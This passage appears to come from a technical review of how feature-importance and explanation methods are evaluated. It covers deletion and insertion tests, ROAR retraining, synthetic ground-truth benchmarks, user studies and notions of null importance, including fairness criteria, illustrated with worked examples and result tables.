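Reyero Lobo and colleagues compare their condition with the axioms of Verdinelli and Wasserman, who require zero importance if and only if the average of y, given all the features, does not depend on x_j. The two conditions usually agree, but they differ if x_1 determines the average of y and x_2 determines only how widely y varies around it. In that case, x_2 has zero importance under Verdinelli and Wasserman's condition but some importance under Reyero Lobo and colleagues' condition. Even the choice of when importance should be zero therefore depends on whether the analyst wants to predict the average or the whole distribution.

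Verdinelli and Wasserman also require that the importance of x_j not depend on its correlation with the other features, and that it equal β_j² in a linear model. Suppose y = x_1 + x_2 plus noise, where each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their rule gives each feature an importance of 1, but the loss in accuracy from removing it, R_−j − R_all, is 0.19. Both measures satisfy the axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues here, because neither is zero. Variance and range also satisfy it in the example of the tide and the dam, although they rank the tide and the dam in opposite orders.

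Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept this freedom. They ask analysts to first define the quantity they want, then estimate it and provide statistical guarantees, such as a limit on false discoveries. In a model of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. Someone interested in what each adds may want to reduce both scores for the overlap, while someone looking for useful predictors may not. The axiom permits either, so the analyst has to choose before calculating the scores.

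## Tests that stand in for ground truth

Axioms don't narrow the choice to one definition, so many researchers score importance methods by experiment instead. They remove the features that a method ranks highest, create data whose important features they know, or watch people use the explanations. Each test needs a rule for what counts as a good result, and most of these rules contain a definition of importance.

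### Deletion and insertion

In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests for image classifiers. The deletion test takes a photograph that the classifier labels confidently and replaces its pixels with a plain value such as black, starting with those the method scored highest. If the ranking is good, the classifier's confidence should drop quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the real pixels in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly. Each test's score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels changed. In an example from Hama and colleagues, integrated gradients ranks the pixels in a photograph of an albatross. The deletion area is 0.27, which means that roughly 27% of the pixels must be replaced before the network stops recognizing the bird.

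They also adapted the tests to models that predict a number. Let x^(k) be the hybrid that takes its k highest-scoring features from the explained case x and the rest from a baseline b. As k goes from 0 to d, the prediction moves from f(b) to f(x). Every ranking has the same two endpoints, so Hama and colleagues subtract the area under the straight line between them:

area = Σ_k f(x^(k)) − ((d + 1)/2) × (f(b) + f(x)), summed over k = 0, ..., d

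In the deletion test, the features enter in the opposite order, and the score is the area between the line and the curve below it. A random ranking has an expected area of zero in both tests if f is additive, but if f has interactions, only the sum of the two areas has an expected value of zero.

To see what the area measures, suppose the prediction at the baseline is 0. Switching feature 1 alone adds 3, switching feature 2 alone adds 2, and switching feature 3 alone adds 1, but switching features 1 and 2 together adds 1.5 less than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1.

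| Order of insertion | Successive predictions | Area above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (by Shapley value) | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 2.5 |

The ranking by exact Shapley value scores worse on the insertion test. The test adds feature 2 only once, after feature 1, when it raises the prediction by 0.5. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which feature 2 comes before feature 1 and raises the prediction by 2. The insertion test therefore uses its own definition of importance, in which the best ranking is the one that raises the prediction fastest. Hama and colleagues prove that the two definitions give the same ranking when f is an increasing function of an additive model, as in logistic regression.

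The result also depends on the baseline. Hama and colleagues tested several methods on a neural network that predicts invariant mass from records of electron collisions at CERN. The table gives the average insertion areas for three baselines: a nearby collision with a very different prediction, a random collision, and an artificial case with the average value of every feature. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to the model's outputs at hybrid points.

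| Method | Nearby collision | Random collision | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 18.5 | 30.4 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 28.4 | 21.5 |
| LIME | 17.3 | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Gradient times input | 7.6 | 14.7 | 21.6 |

LIME scores far better than gradient times input with the first two baselines and far worse with the third. One likely reason is that Hama and colleagues rescaled the features to average zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly compares each feature with zero, which is its average in the rescaled data.

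Most of the inputs along these curves are hybrids, so the tests have the same problem with impossible inputs. One pair of collisions had an insertion area of more than 150, about five times the average for random baselines, because the network responded wildly to artificial inputs between the two. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both correctly found the features that set off this response, so they scored very well on the test for explaining behaviour that no real collision would trigger.

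The choice of replacement matters for images too. Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels to a blurred picture rather than a grey one because the classifier might classify an oval patch of pixels on plain grey as a balloon. Hama and colleagues cite a finding by Fel and colleagues that the first few pixels restored can strongly influence an insertion score, when the picture still looks nothing like a photograph.

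### Opposite rankings from the same collisions

The test can avoid artificial inputs by averaging over real cases. In a conditional version, Hama and colleagues replace the prediction at each hybrid with the average prediction for observed cases that resemble the case being explained on its k highest-scoring features. Cohort Shapley uses the same average as its value function.

They ran both versions on 2,000 of the CERN collisions, none of which were in the network's training data. Each collision has 16 features, such as the energies, momenta and charges of the two particles. In the conditional test, two values counted as similar if they differed by at most 10% of the feature's range. In the interventional test, each collision had a nearby baseline that differed from it on all 16 features. From the 20 closest such collisions, they chose the one with the most different prediction.

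The table gives the average insertion areas. IGCS is the fast version of cohort Shapley based on integrated gradients. Kernel weighting adapts the method of Aas and colleagues, which gives closer cases more weight.

| Method | Conditional test | Interventional test |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.213 | 5.807 |
| IGCS | 9.726 | 6.077 |
| Kernel weighting | 6.569 | 8.759 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.260 | 18.289 |
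| Kernel SHAP | not tested | 18.535 |

The two tests rank the four methods they have in common in exactly opposite orders. The deletion areas reverse in the same way. Cohort Shapley scores higher than integrated gradients in the conditional test, 9.176 to 2.192, and lower in the interventional one, 5.884 to 16.315. Hama and colleagues expected each kind of method to do better on its own kind of test, but did not prove that it must.

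Only the rankings are comparable across the two columns. The interventional test starts from a collision chosen because its prediction is very different, while the conditional test starts from the average of all collisions, so the interventional areas can be larger. The score of 18.289 for integrated gradients therefore doesn't mean that they do better on their own test than cohort Shapley does on its own.

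The conditional test was also somewhat unfair to integrated gradients. Hama and colleagues computed its scores for each collision against each of the other 1,999, so every ranking explained the difference from one particular collision, but the test evaluated the ranking by the difference from the overall average. Averaging the scores over the baselines first might have narrowed the gap. In the interventional test, any method that needed a baseline used the same nearby collisions as the test itself, though cohort Shapley doesn't need one.

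The two definitions still overlap, since cohort Shapley did much better than a random ranking in the interventional test. But a different method came out best in each test, so anyone choosing a method would first have to decide whether importance should be conditional or interventional.

### Removing features and retraining

Another response to artificial inputs is to train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues did this in 2018 with ResNet-50, a standard image network, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

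Hooker and colleagues designed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which uses an importance method to rank the pixels of every training and test image. It replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour and trains five new networks on each altered data set. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster as more pixels are replaced. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered data sets.

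Three gradient methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector that does not use the network. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of an image did not help, but squaring the scores before averaging, or taking their variance, beat the random ranking by a wide margin. Squaring without averaging lifted the three methods slightly above random. So part of their failure came from ranking pixels with large negative scores last, although these can matter as much for accuracy as pixels with large positive scores.

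ROAR measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is retrained without a group of features. This is the accuracy definition, R_−j − R_all, applied to groups instead of single features. The retrained model is not the one the scores describe, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, so ROAR does not measure what the original model relies on. They argue, however, that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model too.

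Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two questions with artificial data. All 16 features contain some multiple of a shared noise term, and four of them also contain a weak signal that determines the label. They removed features in the order of the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. A least-squares model quickly lost accuracy unless they retrained it, in which case it lost none until all 12 were gone.

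They concluded that testing without retraining had wrongly made a bad ranking look good. However, their formula for the data implies that the original model generally gives weight to the 12 features because they help cancel the noise in the other four, like the microphone that records only the hum. The original model did depend on the 12 features, but a model retrained without them can cancel the noise by comparing the remaining four with one another. Both results are correct, but testing without retraining describes the fitted model, while testing with retraining describes the information in the data.

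Redundancy causes a second problem, which Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until the last of them is removed. Hama and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied ROAR to the CERN data and to a model of house prices. The error grew at almost the same rate throughout, so removing the top-ranked features did about as much damage as removing the others. Either the rankings were poor or the remaining features could replace the removed ones. The second explanation is plausible for the CERN data, because only 8 of the 16 features are independent and the rest are calculated from them.

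Removing pixels can also leave information behind. If a method marks exactly the pixels of a bird, replacing them with grey leaves a bird-shaped patch that a retrained network can learn to recognize. The method might then score worse than one that marks scattered pixels.

Later researchers have tried to keep the benefit of retraining while using less computation or avoiding some of its flaws. Sridhar and colleagues mention GOAR, a 2024 method that also trains on masked inputs, and a 2022 proposal by Rong and colleagues that uses random noise. Other researchers build models with a special way to represent missing parts of the input.

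The sufficiency test checks whether a model stays as confident when it is given only the highest-ranked features. Sridhar and colleagues report that their linear correction improved explanations' sufficiency scores on brain scans. But they fitted the correction to reproduce the full-input prediction from masked inputs, so it could raise confidence on masked inputs under any ranking. The better scores don't by themselves show that the rankings improved.

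No single test has replaced ROAR. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a 2026 review that counts more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families. It also cites several studies that found many of these metrics unreliable.

### Planting the answer

Artificial data seem to provide a ground truth, because whoever writes the formula knows which features matter. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings, a tail and a body, and the combination of parts determines its class. Some training images have parts missing, so a bird without wings is a familiar input. This avoids the distribution shift without requiring a second model.

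Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of part j as the change in the model's output when that part is removed:

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

They distinguish this truth about the model from a truth about how the data arose. The truth about the model exists even when the model is poor, because a model that relies on the wrong part still responds in a definite way when that part is removed. They extend the idea to black-and-white silhouettes and to time series made by tracing a bird's outline and recording each point's distance from the centre.

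For tables, they use three features that each take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 when

0.5 sin(πx_1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx_2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx_3/2) > 0.6

In this test, a feature's true importance is the change in the trained network's output when that feature falls by one step. To compare a method's scores with the true importances, the test converts each set to shares of its total, then adds up the smaller of the two shares for each feature. A perfect match gives 1.

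On silhouettes, the six methods tested scored between 0.29 and 0.38. On time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input, did best with 0.52. Results on tables varied more.

| Method | Match with the planted truth, tables |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The gradient's near-perfect score probably reflects the definition of importance more than the quality of the method. A change in output over a very small step is almost exactly a slope, so the planted truth is close to the gradient by construction. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP measured a different quantity because they compared the case with a baseline of zeros.

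Applying both definitions to the sum on the left of the formula, at the point (1, 0.5, 0.5), shows how much they differ. The sine curve is flat at x_1 = 1, so lowering x_1 by one step has hardly any effect. But raising x_1 from 0 to 1 contributes more than the other two features together.

| Share of credit | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change over one step | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Change from zero | 65% | 23% | 12% |

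A method that reproduced the second row exactly would score only 0.36 against the first. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method works best everywhere, but at least for tabular data, the scores also depend on whether a method shares the benchmark's definition of importance.

Removing one part at a time also has the weakness shown by the two identical barometers. If a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify its class, the framework assigns both a true importance of zero, so it scores a method that splits the credit between them as wrong.

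The tetromino benchmark in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* counts a background pixel as unimportant if the model uses it only to cancel noise. It could therefore penalize a method for scoring such a pixel as important, even though a benchmark whose ground truth comes from removing parts would count that score as correct.

A planted formula settles some questions. If f(x) = x_1x_2² and the data also contain an unrelated feature x_3, all the definitions in this case give x_3 a score of zero, so a method that gives it a large score is wrong. But the formula doesn't determine whether x_1 should get a third of the credit, as under integrated gradients, or half, as under baseline Shapley. It also doesn't determine whether x_3 should get credit as a proxy if x_3 is correlated with x_1.

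Only one of the tetromino benchmark's two measures stays within this limit. Precision takes the highest-scoring pixels and counts how many belong to the shapes, so it doesn't matter how a method divides credit among them. The earth mover's distance measures how far credit would have to move across the image to match the answer key. The key must therefore assign a definite amount of credit to each pixel, which requires more than knowing which pixels matter.

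Real data sometimes come with a formula too. Physicists can calculate the invariant mass in the CERN data from the energies and momenta, with an average error of 0.6%. The formula doesn't use the charges, so if a method gives them a large share of the credit, either the network or the method is flawed. However, the formula can be written with a particle's momentum in two directions or with the magnitude and angle calculated from them, and it doesn't determine which pair should get the credit.

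### Sanity checks

Some tests check only for signs that a method has failed. Hama and colleagues summarize two such tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the importance maps before and after. The second scrambled the labels in the training data. Some methods produced almost the same maps despite these changes, so their maps could not explain what the network had learned. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

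In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues tested importance methods on a model with a flaw they had planted. They gave each class of training image its own kind of background, confirmed that the model had learned to use the backgrounds, and then checked whether the methods revealed this.

A score about the model must pass these checks, but passing them is not enough to choose between scores. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both depend on the model, yet they give different scores for x_1x_2². The checks also apply only to scores about the model. Cohort Shapley can explain the recorded outcomes instead of the predictions, and those scores rightly stay the same when someone randomizes the network.

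A method that does well on another test still needs the checks. In the CERN comparison, Hama and colleagues included uniqueness Shapley, a score that measures how much each feature sets a case apart from the others and never uses the predictions. In the conditional deletion test, its area was 3.117, higher than the 2.192 for integrated gradients. Unusual values often occur with unusual predictions, so a method that doesn't use the model can still find some of the features that change the average.

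### Asking the people who use the scores

None of these tests measures whether an explanation helps anyone. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) gave explanations based on eight versions of the Shapley value to 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on credit, income, maternal health and card fraud.

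Each screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short sentences based on them. The layout stayed the same, and only the version of the Shapley value varied at random. Some cases had no explanation, as a control. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

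The versions differ in how they fill in missing features. Besides the baseline, interventional and conditional versions, the study included four others:

- Uniform: every value within a feature's range is equally likely.
- Independent: each missing feature comes from a different random case.
- Counterfactual: the values come from altered cases that receive a different prediction.
- Filtered: the values come from real cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

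The table shows two automatic tests alongside the human results. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion. The last three columns are odds ratios, adjusted for factors such as case difficulty. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, it means the same odds as for the average explanation.

| Version | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
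|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Average baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Interventional | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Independent | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

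The version with the best deletion score confused people the most, and the one with the best insertion score was the second most confusing. The baseline of zeros also made the median review 16% longer. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume they are easier to use.

No version reliably changed accuracy, but the conditional, counterfactual and average-baseline versions clearly raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The concern is reasonable, but evidence that people accepted wrong predictions more often when they saw an explanation would support it better. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the baseline of zeros runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.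 The study included only five professionals, so it provides little evidence about experts in particular.

This test doesn't assume any definition of importance, because it measures what happens when people use the importance scores. For the same reason, it can't show that the scores are correct. An explanation can describe a model exactly and still not help anyone spot fraud, particularly if the model's risk score is already on the screen.

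### Checking an estimate against its own definition

Once analysts have fixed a definition, including the baseline or the rule for similar cases, they can test the narrower question of how well a fast method estimates the value that the definition specifies. The audit needed such a check because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values quickly. They compared the networks' predictions with a slower, more thorough calculation for each version. The two methods agreed on the most important feature 90% of the time for the baseline of zeros and 80% for the interventional version, but only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one.

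The conditional and counterfactual versions raised confidence the most, and the approximations that participants saw were least accurate for these two. The study attributes the differences between versions to their definitions, but approximation error could be part of the reason for these two.

The area tests are also more useful for comparing methods that aim at the same definition. Nobody can compute cohort Shapley exactly for the molecules with 1,024 features, so Hama and colleagues used the conditional insertion test to compare two approximations, IGCS and a random sample of orders. In about half a second per molecule, IGCS reached an area of 0.318 and sampling reached 0.052. With half a million samples, which took 75 seconds, sampling reached only 0.149. The sampled scores are correct on average, but so noisy that the ranking is unreliable.

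This is good evidence that IGCS ranks the features better under a conditional definition. It doesn't prove that the scores are close to the exact Shapley values, because the area depends only on the order of the features, and the exact Shapley order may not have the largest area. An analyst can check the scores themselves by comparing them with exact values, under the same definition, on a problem with few enough features to calculate every value.

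## Matching a definition to a purpose

Several definitions remain after applying axioms and benchmarks, but a purpose can give a reason to prefer one of them. Zero importance is a useful place to start. People who can't agree on how much income matters to a loan decision can often say what would convince them that it doesn't matter at all, and their answers show which question they are asking.

### Five meanings of "does not matter"

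Raskutti and colleagues call each such answer a null importance, after the null hypothesis in statistics. Besides their conditions for causes, accuracy and predictions, they define two for statistical association.

| Notion | Feature x_j does not matter if |
|---|---|
| Functional | the model's output never depends on x_j |
| Marginal | x_j by itself carries no information about y |
| Conditional | x_j adds no information about y to what the other features provide |
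| Risk-based | the best model in a chosen class is just as accurate without x_j |
| Causal | setting x_j by intervention leaves the distribution of y unchanged |

The functional notion also has local versions. If a bank approves everyone who earns more than $40,000, small changes in income don't change the decision for an applicant who earns $60,000, although income determines every decision.

A method designed for one notion can serve another wherever the two coincide. Raskutti and colleagues prove four results about when this happens.

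- Functional and conditional nulls coincide if y equals f(x) exactly, f varies smoothly enough with x_j, and x_j can still vary over a continuous range when the other features are fixed. Two identical barometers violate the last requirement. A model that averages them depends on both, but neither adds information to the other.
- Conditional and risk-based nulls coincide if the class of models contains the true distribution of y given the features, and the error measure rewards getting the whole distribution right. Squared error rewards only getting the average right.
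- Marginal and causal nulls coincide if someone assigns x_j at random, as in a drug trial.
- If x_j is independent of the other features, a conditional null implies a marginal null. The reverse does not hold.

The reverse fails for the exclusive-or function, which is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. As in the earlier example of matching coins, each coin is marginally null but not conditionally null. Raskutti and colleagues offer a second example, in which y equals x_1, and x_2 is unrelated to y. It doesn't work, because x_2 adds no information about y if you already know x_1.

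A feature's importance can depend on the class of models considered. Suppose the price of a square plot depends on its area, and the data include both the area and the side length. The area column adds no information, since it is the side length squared. But a linear model can't square the side length, so it loses accuracy without the area column. An analyst who considers only linear models will therefore find the area column important.

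Even a method aimed at the right notion of importance may not identify it. An integrated gradient is zero if the model ignores the feature, but it can also be zero because increases and decreases along the path cancel out. Shapley values of accuracy can be nonzero even for a feature that adds nothing once the others are known. For example, suppose x_1 affects x_2, x_2 affects x_3, and x_3 affects y, with some noise added at each step. Given x_3, x_1 adds nothing, yet it gets credit in every order where it comes before the other two. The loss of accuracy after refitting, R_−j − R_all, has neither problem, because it is zero exactly when the feature is null in the risk-based sense. Anyone who plans to discard features with a score of zero therefore needs to know what a zero means for the method they use.

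### Fairness criteria as kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues also interpret fairness criteria this way. Each criterion specifies a sense in which a protected attribute, such as race, should not matter.

| Criterion | Requirement | Kind of null |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Predictions are independent of race | Marginal |
| Equalized odds | Predictions are independent of race among people with the same outcome | Conditional |
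| Equality of opportunity | The same, but only among people with the favourable outcome | Conditional |
| Proxy fairness | A feature adds no information about race to what the other features provide | Conditional, with race in place of y |
| Individual fairness | Changing race alone does not change a person's prediction | Local functional |
| Counterfactual fairness | Intervening on race does not change the distribution of predictions | Causal |

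The redlining bank's decisions depend only on the applicant's district. The bank passes the functional test because its formula ignores race. It fails demographic parity because it approves 10% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants. If all the applicants would repay, it fails equalized odds by the same margin. It also fails counterfactual fairness if race affects where people live.

The table simplifies some of these criteria. Individual fairness is usually the broader requirement that similar people get similar predictions, and much of the difficulty is deciding who is similar. Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, not people with the same features, so testing whether race adds information to the other features does not check it. In the COMPAS audit, race's score for the predictions was relevant to demographic parity, while its score for the residuals was relevant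 to who bears the errors. Raskutti and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a model cannot in general satisfy several of these criteria at once, so an auditor has to choose a criterion before choosing a score.

### An interaction and a proxy

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, use a small example to show how far definitions about accuracy can diverge. Let Z and W be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

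y = Z × W + noise

A third variable, Q, is a proxy for Z. It has the same mean and variance, its correlation with Z is r, and it has no effect of its own on y. For example, W could be the dose of a drug, Z the result of an expensive laboratory test, and Q the score on a cheap questionnaire that correlates with the test result.

Let v(u) be the variance in y explained by the best prediction from the variables in u. No variable explains anything alone, because the effect of Z is as often negative as positive when W is unknown, and the same is true of W when Z is unknown. Z and W together explain 1, and adding Q doesn't change this. Someone with only W and Q can estimate Z as rQ, so these two explain r². Z and Q together explain nothing.

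Marginal importance is v of a single variable, so it is 0 for all three. Conditional importance is the loss when one variable is removed from the full set, which gives

Z: 1 − r²  W: 1  Q: 0

The Shapley value averages the increments over the six orders. Q adds something only in the order W, Q, Z, where it adds r². Z adds 1 when it comes directly after W with Q still missing, and 1 − r² in the two orders where it comes last. W adds 1 directly after Z, r² directly after Q, and 1 in the two orders where it comes last. The averages are

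Z: 1/2 − r²/3  W: 1/2 + r²/6  Q: r²/6

The table gives the values for r = 0.9. The last row adds permutation importance for the model f = Z × W, which is the increase in expected squared error when one input is shuffled.

| Definition | Z | W | Q | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | How useful is this variable on its own? |
| Conditional | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | What do we lose by dropping only this variable? |
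| Shapley | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 | How should the variables share the credit for prediction? |
| Permutation | 2 | 2 | 0 | How much does this model rely on this input? |

Z and W have the same role in the formula, so permutation importance gives them equal scores. Conditional and Shapley importance score W much higher than Z, because Q can largely replace Z but no other feature can replace W.

A hospital that wants to save money by dropping one measurement should use conditional importance. Dropping the laboratory test would lose 0.19 of the explainable variance, and dropping the questionnaire would lose none. But these figures apply only if the hospital keeps every other measurement. If it drops the test, the conditional importance of the questionnaire rises from 0 to 0.81.

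Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend marginal importance for screening variables and for judging a cheap measurement on its own. Screening variables one at a time is risky, and in their example it would discard all three. They recommend Shapley importance when several correlated measurements capture the same thing and the credit has to be divided among them. They also define structural importance, a yes-or-no measure for analysts who only want to know whether the best possible prediction depends on a variable. In their example, the answer is yes for Z and W and no for Q.

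Yasenov and Adams-Cohen designed their study mainly to test tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take the labelled rows of a new table as context and make predictions without further training. They generated data from known formulas so that they could calculate the true importance under each definition, and they matched each definition with a suitable estimator. They compared two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted-tree programs and a penalized linear regression. They did this for 48 combinations of sample size, number of features, correlation and type of formula, with 50 simulated data sets for each. The table shows average scores for the nonlinear formulas, and a score of 1 is perfect.

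| Definition | Measure | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Share of important variables found | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.85 |
| Conditional | Rank correlation with the truth | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Shapley | Rank correlation with the truth | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.82 |

The foundation models had a clear advantage for marginal importance, a smaller one for conditional importance, and a negligible one for Shapley importance. They did worse than boosted trees in one difficult setting, with 50 features, 1,000 cases, only interactions and a correlation of 0.9. The foundation models found 67% and 57% of the conditionally important variables there, compared with 75% for the trees. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that part of the foundation models' advantage elsewhere may come from the test itself. They tuned the trees on the full set of features and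 reused those settings for models with a single feature, which probably led to overfitting.

### Cost, access and the choices left to the user

Even when one definition fits the purpose, the analyst may not be able to compute it. Computing exact Shapley values for 16 features takes 524,288 increments per case, and for 1,024 features the number of increments has more than 300 digits.

Approximations differ greatly in computing time. On the molecules with 1,024 features, Hama and colleagues found that half a second of IGCS, the gradient form of cohort Shapley, did better in the insertion test than 75 seconds of sampling. The gap in the deletion scores was wider, at 0.637 against 0.179. Quadrupling the number of integration steps raised the insertion score of IGCS only from 0.318 to 0.330. These results favour IGCS for someone who wants a conditional score, but they don't help someone who wants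 an interventional one.

Refitting takes a lot of computation. Measuring the loss from dropping each of 50 features takes 51 fits, and a Shapley value of accuracy requires results for far more sets of features. Even without refitting their model, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen computed Shapley estimates only for data with 10 features, because 50 would have taken too much computation.

Access to the model also limits the choice. Hama and colleagues distinguish methods such as TreeSHAP that work for only one kind of model, methods that can query any model, and "model-free" methods that need only a table of cases and predictions. Only a model-free method can explain a secret tool such as COMPAS, or a model's residuals. But because it uses only recorded cases, it can't show how the model would treat a kind of applicant who has never applied.

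Some methods explain a model by fitting a second one, which may itself need explaining. Cohort Shapley and IGCS instead require the user to supply a similarity rule, which Hama and colleagues admit is a burden.

The next table compares local methods on these points and on the three central choices. It draws on comparisons by Mase and colleagues and by Hama and colleagues.

| Method | Needs from the model | Impossible inputs | Credit for unused variables | Cost with many features | Second fitted model | User's main choice |
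|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | Output at any input | Yes | No | Exponential unless sampled | None | Baseline |
| Kernel SHAP | Output at any input | Yes | No | Moderate, approximate | Weighted regression | Reference cases |
| LIME | Output at any input | Yes | No | Moderate | Simple local model | What counts as nearby |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives | Possible | No | Low | None | Baseline |
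| TreeSHAP, original version | Tree structure | No | No | Low | None | None |
| On-manifold Shapley, generative | Output at any input | Rare if the generator is good | Yes | Exponential unless sampled | Neural networks | Network design |
| On-manifold Shapley, supervised | Recorded predictions | No | Yes | Exponential unless sampled | Neural network | Network design |
| Cohort Shapley | Recorded predictions | No | Yes | Exponential unless sampled | None | Similarity rule |
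| IGCS | Recorded predictions | No | Yes | Low | None | Similarity rule |

Hama and colleagues list the generative on-manifold method as using only real observations. Mase and colleagues do not, and they are right, because the method runs the model on artificial cases that a network generates. The two papers also differ on how much computation the method needs, probably because one describes the exact calculation and the other describes the sampled version that people use.

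Mase and colleagues phrase each property as something desirable, but they acknowledge that giving credit to variables the model doesn't use is controversial. They want this for fairness audits, but an engineer looking for simulation inputs to hold constant does not. Avoiding impossible inputs is useful when explaining a real decision but a drawback in a stress test. Even the benefit of requiring no user choices is debatable. TreeSHAP is the only automatic method in the table, and only because the tree's splits determine what a user would otherwise choose.

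### Six purposes

The table pairs common purposes with definitions that suit them.

| Purpose | Question | Suitable definition |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | What does this model respond to? | Interventional scores, permutation, and direct tests on chosen inputs |
| Advice to an applicant | What change would alter the decision? | The model's output after specific, feasible changes |
| Fairness audit | Do decisions or errors vary with race? | Conditional scores that include race, for predictions and residuals |
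| Screening | Which variables deserve a closer look? | Marginal importance, with a separate check for interactions |
| Deciding what to measure | What would we lose without this measurement? | Loss of accuracy after refitting without it |
| Scientific inference | What produces the outcome? | Causal effects from experiments, or conditional association as a lead |

For debugging, the score should describe only the model, but it should also cover a wide enough range of inputs. Raskutti and colleagues computed gradient maps for ten images of the digit zero, including the five that a network had classified most confidently. The maps for those five were almost blank because the network's output had saturated. Someone debugging the network could conclude that it was not using the image. Integrated gradients still produced clear patterns for those five images.

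Applicants want to know how a change would affect their prediction, and most scores don't measure that. Sarpong and Commey list "increasing this feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score" among the claims that no standard method supports without strong further assumptions. Even in a linear model, an applicant with an average income gets an interventional score of zero for income, however much a raise would help. Running the model with the higher income is better. If other features would change along with income, such as the applicant's debts, the new input should include those changes.

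Sarpong and Commey's general advice for tabular data is to use interventional TreeSHAP by default and to discuss the conditional version where correlations are structural and meaningful. That default suits explaining one model's formula, but an auditor who relied on it would miss redlining.

Screening may cover thousands of variables, so people test them one at a time to limit computation. The choice of test still matters. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and y = x², the correlation between them is zero although x determines y. Mutual information detects this relationship because it measures any kind of dependence. But when applied to one variable at a time, it still misses both coins in the exclusive-or example. When theory suggests an interaction, the analyst should test the pair together.

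An analyst deciding which variables to measure should remove them in the combinations that might be dropped, such as two identical barometers together.

Scientific inference is the hardest purpose to match, because "what matters" in biology can mean several things. Raskutti and colleagues discuss experiments that switch off one gene at a time and record how active the others become. Disturbing a cell can change gene activity in similar ways whichever gene is switched off. A model that learns only this shared response can look accurate without learning the effects of switching off particular genes, so a fair test compares it with a baseline that already includes the shared response.

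Such an experiment can also answer two causal questions: what total effect switching off gene A has on gene B, and what effect it has directly, rather than through other genes. Raskutti and colleagues suggest that the direct effect is better suited to finding drug targets. That seems right for someone mapping how the genes are connected. But a doctor who wants to reduce the activity of gene B may care only about the total effect, since a drug against A works whether it affects B directly or through other genes. The direct effect is also harder to establish, because comparing cells in which all the other genes are equally active isn't enough if something unmeasured affects both B and those genes.

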